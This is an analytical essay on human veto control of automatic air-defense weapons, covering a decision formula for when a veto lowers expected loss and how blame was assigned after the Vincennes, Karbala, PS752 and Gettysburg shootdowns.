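Whether a veto makes a defense safer can partly be calculated. Suppose a system fires by default. As before, π is the chance that the track is a real attack, *L* is the loss if a real attack gets through, and *F* is the loss if the system shoots a friend or a civilian. Let *h* be the chance that the operator vetoes a wrong shot, and *f* the chance that the operator vetoes a right one.

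With probability 1 − π the shot is wrong, and the veto then saves *hF* on average. With probability π the shot is right, and the veto then costs *fL*. The veto reduces the expected loss only if

(1 − π)*hF* > π*fL*

or, equivalently, if

*h* / *f* > πL / ((1 − π)F)

Suppose 99 percent of the system's shots are right (π = 0.99) and a wrong shot is five times as bad as a missed attack (F = 100, L = 20). Because right shots are 99 times as common as wrong ones, the veto reduces expected harm only if the operator is about 20 times as likely to veto a wrong shot as a right one. An operator who vetoes half of the wrong shots can therefore veto at most about 2.5 percent of the right ones.

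The required ratio varies a great deal between situations:

| Situation | π | F | L | *h* / *f* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile label, heavy raid | 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 19.8 |
| Missile label, lighter raid | 0.95 | 100 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Missile label, few attacks | 0.90 | 100 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Possible airliner | 0.60 | 200 | 20 | 0.15 |

An operator who vetoes at random has a ratio of 1. That is too low for the first three rows, where firing is the right default, so an uninformed veto does harm there, and Davidovic is right to that extent. In the last row, even random vetoes would help, because the system should not fire by default at something that might be an airliner.

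In the ten-second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the more biased group corrected the machine's errors at about eight times the rate at which it changed correct answers to wrong ones. A veto that accurate would help in the lighter raid but do harm in the heavy one. The experiment is only a loose guide to how a missile crew would perform.

Unlike a shortage of information, a shortage of time can reduce the benefit of a veto without changing the ratio of *h* to *f*. In the earlier example, the operator calls a headquarters that recognizes 80 percent of friendly aircraft and mistakes 1 percent of attackers for friends. The ratio is 80, well above the 19.8 needed in the heavy raid, and the veto reduces the expected loss by 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 per engagement. If the operator has time to finish only one call in five and lets the system fire in the other cases, both *h* and *f* fall to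 a fifth of their former values. The ratio is still 80, but the veto now reduces the expected loss by only 0.12 per engagement.

A short window makes a good veto less useful, but the veto does harm only when operators who run out of time stop shots because they are unsure, instead of leaving the default alone. If an operator in the same position also vetoed 5 percent of all shots out of nervousness, the loss would be far greater than the 0.12 gained.

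The three conditions set by Bode and Watts could raise *h* without raising *f* by much. An operator who knows that the software sometimes mislabels descending jets as anti-radiation missiles can doubt that label and accept the others, whereas an operator with only a general distrust of the machine will stop more shots of both kinds.

Numbers also make Davidovic's worry about testing clearer. Suppose operators veto 60 percent of wrong shots and 10 percent of right ones. The developers then remove a display detail that makes operators hesitate, and the rates fall to 20 and 1 percent. In the heavy raid, the veto used to add 1.38 to the expected loss. Now it makes almost no difference, which is an improvement even though the operator contributes nothing. With few attacks, as in the third row, the veto used to reduce the loss by 4.2 and now reduces it by only 1.8. A military that tested only heavy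 raids would approve the new display without noticing that it had made the veto less useful when attacks are few.

### Two numbers that are hard to find

Militaries rarely seem to publish *h* or *f*. Accident reports describe single failures, and tests usually report how often the whole system hits or misses. A Department of Defense directive requires the department's research office to oversee minimum risk and reliability thresholds for the autonomous part of a weapon, but it sets none for the operator's veto.

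Testers can measure *f* in a simulator. To be 95 percent sure that it is below 2.5 percent, they need about 120 simulated attacks in a row in which no operator wrongly stops the shot. Measuring *h* is harder because wrong shots have to be rare enough to surprise people. If one track in a hundred is friendly and the testers want 50 such tracks, they need 5,000 engagements. At a minute each, that takes 83 hours, which is a lot for one crew but manageable for a force with many. Testers could save time by making friendly tracks more common, but crews would then be more suspicious than they are on a real watch, and the measured *h* would be too high.

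Without these figures, nobody can say whether the veto in a particular system passes the test. This is equally a problem for those who defend the veto as a safeguard and those who say it makes things worse.

### Must control reach every shot?

Good measurements would settle only part of the dispute. Suppose a navy showed that operators using the veto on its close-in guns stopped almost no wrong shots and occasionally stopped right ones. On Davidovic's view, the navy would have no safety reason to keep the veto. Someone who locates control in the earlier decisions could agree, if the captain had set sensible limits. Bode and Watts would more likely conclude that the navy should not use the guns in that way, because they object to the operator's inability to judge.

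They have a reason that the formula leaves out. The formula counts average losses over many engagements, and limiting the hours the system is on can reduce that average more efficiently than a person can. But the limit doesn't protect an airliner that comes within range during those hours. If someone has to judge whether its passengers may die, a decision the captain made that morning can't replace that judgment, because the captain didn't know they would be there.

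The reply is that an operator with six seconds doesn't judge the shot either. If so, requiring control over each shot means giving the operator enough time and information to judge it, or else not using automatic fire in that situation. If a ship facing sea-skimming missiles stopped using automatic fire, its crew could die. Bode and Watts do not say which existing defenses they would give up, which makes their position harder to assess.

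### A missile and a crewed aircraft

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all targets alike. Davidovic lists the usual arguments for human control as safety, precision, responsibility and dignity. The dignity argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a person. It applies to a crewed aircraft, even one that really is an enemy, but not to a missile with nobody aboard.

The main reason to have a human judge each shot at a missile is therefore the chance that the object is not a missile. For ballistic missiles, speed and height can make that chance very small. An object arriving at 1,700 m/s is not an airliner, so a veto of a few seconds may be enough human control if the radar data are sound. According to Hawley, they were not sound in the Karbala shootdown. An object at 250 m/s could be a cruise missile, a returning jet or an airliner. A few seconds would be too short for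 a human to veto that shot reliably, so a system that waits for consent would be better.

The American directive's exemption does not distinguish missiles from crewed aircraft, because it refers to "materiel targets" and military materiel ordinarily includes both. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people does not clearly separate them either, because a crew that fires at a fighter is aiming at a military object with a person inside. The overdue revision of the directive could limit the exemption to targets whose measured speed and height rule out a crewed aircraft.

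A rule requiring a crew to consent to each shot would be hardest on defenders who face many cruise missiles at once, because the crew might not be able to approve every shot in time. Commanders could close a block of airspace to friendly aircraft and allow automatic fire inside it. Humans would then exercise much of their control through a decision made before the raid.

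## Who is held responsible when the veto fails?

If commanders exercise much of their control before a raid, by choosing a mode and closing airspace, they should share the blame when the system shoots down the wrong aircraft. But the operator at the console had the last chance to stop the shot, so the operator is the easiest person to blame. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studied decision aids at MIT, and Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, have each described a way automation can separate responsibility from control. Cummings writes about what operators feel before they act, and Elish about how other people judge them afterwards.

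### Feeling that the machine decided

A moral buffer is the distance from responsibility that an automated interface can give the person using it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that this distance arises partly because the operator sees a symbol instead of an aircraft with people inside. The operator may also come to treat the computer as an agent, as airline pilots do when they ask "What is it doing?" about their automation. Operators are most likely to do this when a system acts on its own and gives little feedback, as Patriot does in automatic mode.

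People also tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group. Cummings thinks operators can come to treat a computer as another member of the group and pass some of the responsibility to it.

Her main example is a hospital program called APACHE, which estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it before deciding whether to end life support. But if its estimates are usually right, busy staff may start to follow them routinely and feel that the computer made the decision. A doctor still has to act before life support ends, so a moral buffer can form when a system needs human consent as well as when a human can only veto it. A Patriot operator who presses "engage" for every track at the top of the queue may also feel that the computer made the decision.

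Cummings advises designers to have as few people as possible share a decision, so that each feels responsible for it. But designers usually add a second person to catch the first one's mistakes. Near Karbala in 2003, the crews of two batteries and a control post each took the others' reports as confirmation of a missile, and each crew may also have felt less responsible for checking. Giving each person a separate task might avoid this.

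### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation at their expense, whether or not anyone intended this.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They misunderstood what was happening and stalled the aircraft, which hit the water about four minutes later. The French investigators described problems with training and cockpit feedback as well as the crew's mistakes, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

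Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A missile-defense system with a ten-second veto could pass the same kind of test by counting down ten seconds before firing, even if no operator could have checked the track in that time.

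People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and the press blamed the computer. The public also learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicized accidents, when people look for an explanation before investigators have one.

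Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and their news coverage, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. She also writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

### How one console can do both

In automatic mode, an operator who lets the countdown run out can easily feel that the software fired. After a mistake, the same countdown looks like evidence that the operator could have stopped the shot. Cummings writes that Patriot operators in 2003 had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, citing an Army report from that year. She may mean only the countdown, since the British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute in all.

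A short veto window probably strengthens the buffer, because operators with no time to form their own judgment have more reason to regard the decision as the machine's. If the window is half a second, most people will accept that nobody could have acted, as with Therac-25. The operator is probably most likely to be blamed when the window is long enough to look like a real opportunity but too short for a proper check, as ten seconds may be.

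Expected blame can also distort the decision. In the earlier example of a possible airliner, the average loss is 80 if the system fires and 12 if it holds fire, so the operator should stop the shot. But suppose the operator expects to bear only a twentieth of the blame if the software shoots down an airliner, and all of the blame if a veto lets an attacker through. The expected blame is then 80 × 0.05 = 4 for doing nothing and 12 for using the veto. This gives the operator a personal reason to let the system fire, and the operator may learn only afterwards that investigators assign blame differently.

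Punishing wrong shots more harshly could create the opposite problem by giving operators a reason to stop shots that should go ahead. In the earlier heavy raid, 99 percent of shots were right, a wrong shot did 100 units of harm, and a missile that got through did 20. A veto therefore does 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 units of harm on average, and firing does 1. An operator who expects full blame for a wrong shot but only a twenty-fifth of the blame for a missile that gets through faces an expected blame of 1 for firing and about 0.8 for the veto.

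### Do people feel less responsible?

Bruno Berberian and colleagues tested the first step of Cummings's argument in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). When people cause something themselves, they tend to perceive the delay between their action and its result as shorter than it is. Psychologists use this effect as an indirect measure of how much people feel in control. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft under different autopilot settings. The effect weakened as the autopilot did more, and it was related to how much control the participants said they felt. But nobody could get hurt in this task, and people who feel less in control of a flight path may not feel less responsible for a death.

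Cummings relies on older research by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. By her account, 70 percent refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35 percent when the victim was elsewhere and out of contact. The 70 percent figure comes from a version in which participants had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate. When the two people were only in the same room, 60 percent refused to go all the way. Distance still made a large difference, but the experiment did not involve automation. A missile crew is far from its target whether or not software makes the recommendation, so Milgram's results can't show how much the software adds to the effect of distance.

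She also reports interviews that Friedman and Millett conducted with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. The result is more striking because these students knew a lot about computers. However, the interviews covered what they said about responsibility in general, not how they behaved when a computer gave them bad advice.

The experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) may be the most useful one for missile crews, because it varied how accountable people were. Participants in a computerized flight simulation who had to justify their strategies and results followed wrong advice less often, missed fewer events that the automation had failed to report, and performed better overall. This suggests that the military could weaken a moral buffer by telling operators in advance that they will have to explain their decisions. But accountability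 can only help operators who have something to check and enough time to check it. A crew with two seconds for each track would have to explain decisions it had no time to think about.

### Do people blame the operator?

The closest experiment on blame involves cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each a human or a machine, shared control of the car. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

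This supports Elish's idea and suggests that adding a veto nobody can use in time could contribute to the problem by making the software look better. If a system fires at an airliner without human supervision, the error is the machine's alone. If an operator had a veto and did not use it, there seem to be two errors, and the machine may get less blame for the same action.

In *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) report results that point partly the other way. They asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an imaginary autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible and partly excused the humans. This finding and the previous one can both be right, because the weapon in the story acts on its own and nobody fails to press a stop button.

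Both experiments asked members of the public to judge short, invented stories. Military investigators read hundreds of pages of evidence, know more about the equipment, and may have an interest in protecting their crews or their weapons.

### The reprimand after Karbala

After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director at the battalion. According to Hawley, the board faulted him for not ending the engagement after the interceptors had launched, because it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this obvious hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and that their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system.

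There was evidence that the target was not a missile. Officers at another battery examined similar data and held fire, but they had more time. The interceptors hit the F/A-18 in less than ten seconds. In that time, the director would have had to realize that his order had fired them, work out that the target was not a missile, and get an abort order to the battery.

Of the four cases, this one best fits Elish's description. The director had very little time to veto a launch he had apparently not intended, while other people had chosen the confusing standby arrangement and the training. He bore some of the fault, since he gave the order and should have known which mode his batteries were in. But the board reportedly criticized him for failing to stop the interceptors, the part he had the least chance of getting right. Hawley does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand.

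### No punishment after Vincennes

The American response to Iran Air 655 began similarly. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described the leaked findings as clearing Aegis and blaming its operators. Before the Navy released its findings, the Los Angeles Times' *1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster* reported that investigators placed most of the blame on one operations officer. He was Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who coordinated the ship's anti-aircraft systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that he was faulted for not adequately verifying information before passing it to the captain.

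Lustig had less time than the captain, who had 3 minutes and 40 seconds. The false report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Lustig had time to compare two altitude readings, but he would have had to think of it during a gun battle.

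Nobody was disciplined. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew a letter of censure for Lustig. The letter would not have gone into his personnel file, but Carlucci said that with so much publicity "there is no such thing as a non-punitive letter", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. That article attributes the recommendation for the letter to Fogarty's panel, while Admiral Crowe's review attributes the letter to Central Command. The Navy later decorated both Lustig and the captain, who went on to command a unit that trained senior officers in tactics.

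Crowe found no culpable conduct on the ship and held Iran principally responsible, because Iranian gunboats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into it. He wrote that Aegis "performed as designed", but he recommended studying a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and more work on making the displays suit their users. A system can therefore perform as designed while its design contributes to a disaster, as happened with the autopilot on Flight 447.

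The case fits only half of Elish's pattern. The official account blamed the errors on people rather than the technology, but those people were not punished. Victims' families sued the American government and the companies that built Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because the law does not allow such suits over combat activities. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million as part of a settlement with Iran.

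### Prison sentences for Flight 752

Iran punished its crew far more severely. On 16 April 2023, a military court in Tehran convicted ten members of the armed forces. The commander of the Tor-M1 battery received 13 years, ten of them enforceable, and the other nine received one to three years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran Court Issues Sentences Downing Ukraine Flight PS752* (2023). The judgment was still open to appeal, according to IMNA's *Iran's Supreme Court condemns ten military personnel to prison*.

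The 13-year sentence seems to have been more for disobedience than for the deaths. Air Freight News' *Iran sentences 10 airmen to prison over downed Ukraine airliner* reports that three of the years were for the involuntary manslaughter of 176 people. Al-Monitor's *Iran court jails 10 troops over 2020 Ukraine jet downing* (2023) describes a ten-year sentence for defying orders.

If the court's account is right, the commander is a poor example of a crumple zone. His weapon did not fire by itself, and he could have obeyed his orders by holding fire. In this respect he had more control than the Patriot director, even if he believed he had only ten seconds.

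Even if he deserves punishment, others may deserve it too. The victims' families complained that the court had tried "ten low-ranking officers" instead of the main perpetrators, according to Egypt Independent. Probably none of the ten had the power to close Tehran's airspace, so the court may have punished real misconduct at the battery in a way that protected more senior people. Human Rights Watch found that the trial lacked any transparency, which makes it hard to judge how well the court weighed the evidence.

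### Unknown penalties after Gettysburg

American investigators blamed the captain of USS Gettysburg most, but Breaking Defense reports that they found some culpability throughout the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame himself instead of placing it all on the console operators, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the carrier group, according to Marine Corps Times.

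The Navy blacked out names and punishments in the public version of the report, so it is harder to say what happened to anyone involved. U.S. Fleet Forces Command mentions only "appropriate accountability actions". According to TWZ, a senior officer told reporters that these actions covered all the operators involved and that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

Several outlets note that the captain, Justin Hodges, was "relieved" about a month after the shootdown, a word the Navy uses for ordinary handovers as well as dismissals. Officials said Hodges left on schedule, after nearly two years in command, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). By contrast, when the captain of the carrier Harry S. Truman lost his post after a collision two weeks later, the Navy announced that it had lost confidence in him. Hodges's departure is therefore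 no evidence that the Navy punished him, although it may have done so in another way.

Hodges does not fit the crumple-zone pattern well, because he had the authority to hold fire and, according to the investigators, the means to learn about his ship's faulty equipment beforehand. The operators who misidentified the jets without knowing that the IFF had failed might fit it better, but that depends on penalties the Navy has not disclosed.

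Secrecy protects junior sailors from public blame, which matters if they had little control. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether senior officers faced any consequences. The jets' aircrews were upset at what they saw as a lack of accountability, which the investigators said was why accounts of the shootdown appeared on social media. Kirk Lippold, a retired commander who captained USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to know who was held accountable.

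### When the commander chose the mode

The severity of the response in these four cases did not match the number of deaths or how much time people had to act. A shootdown that killed one pilot led to a proposed reprimand, while one that killed 290 people led to no discipline. Investigators would better judge whether blame is fair by asking how much each person could have changed the outcome.

In an earlier example, a ship that left its automatic mode on for six months would fire about 4.4 wrong shots on average. If the window is so short that a careful operator could stop only a tenth of them, the operator would prevent 0.44. The captain could prevent almost all 4.4, about ten times as many, by turning the mode on only during raids, for 20 hours in total. If the captain left the mode on without a good reason, the captain should get most of the blame for a wrong shot, even though the operator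 was the last person who could have stopped it.

U.S. Navy regulations support this approach by calling a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship "absolute". International law uses the term command responsibility more narrowly. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control, but only if they knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

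Command responsibility rarely fits a failed veto because it requires a crime by a subordinate. An operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a missile usually lacks the intent that a war crime requires, and the software is not a subordinate. A commander who carelessly left automatic mode on near a civil air route would instead have to answer for that decision directly, for example under a military's own rules on neglect of duty.

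### If nobody is at the console

Some people want to keep an operator so that there is always somebody to hold responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that if a weapon learns and chooses targets for itself, its programmers can't foresee what it will do, its commander can't control it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. In his view, it would be wrong to use such a weapon because nobody could fairly answer for its crimes.

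This argument is weaker for systems like Patriot, which follow rules that people wrote. Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about the kind of errors that occurred in 2003, so developers and commanders could have foreseen them. They can be responsible whether or not an operator is watching. Keeping an operator who can't judge the shots, only to have someone to blame, would deliberately create a moral crumple zone.

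In practice, it is hard to show who decided what. Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modeled on the documents patients use to decide on their medical care before they become too ill to choose. A directive for a missile-defense system could name the officer who authorized automatic fire and specify the targets, area and hours covered. Investigators could then compare a wrong shot with what the officer had approved.

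Signing a directive would make an officer fairly responsible only if the officer knew how the system could fail. A Patriot officer in Kuwait in 2003 who signed one without knowing about the false tracks in Jordan could have been blamed in place of the people who had withheld that information.
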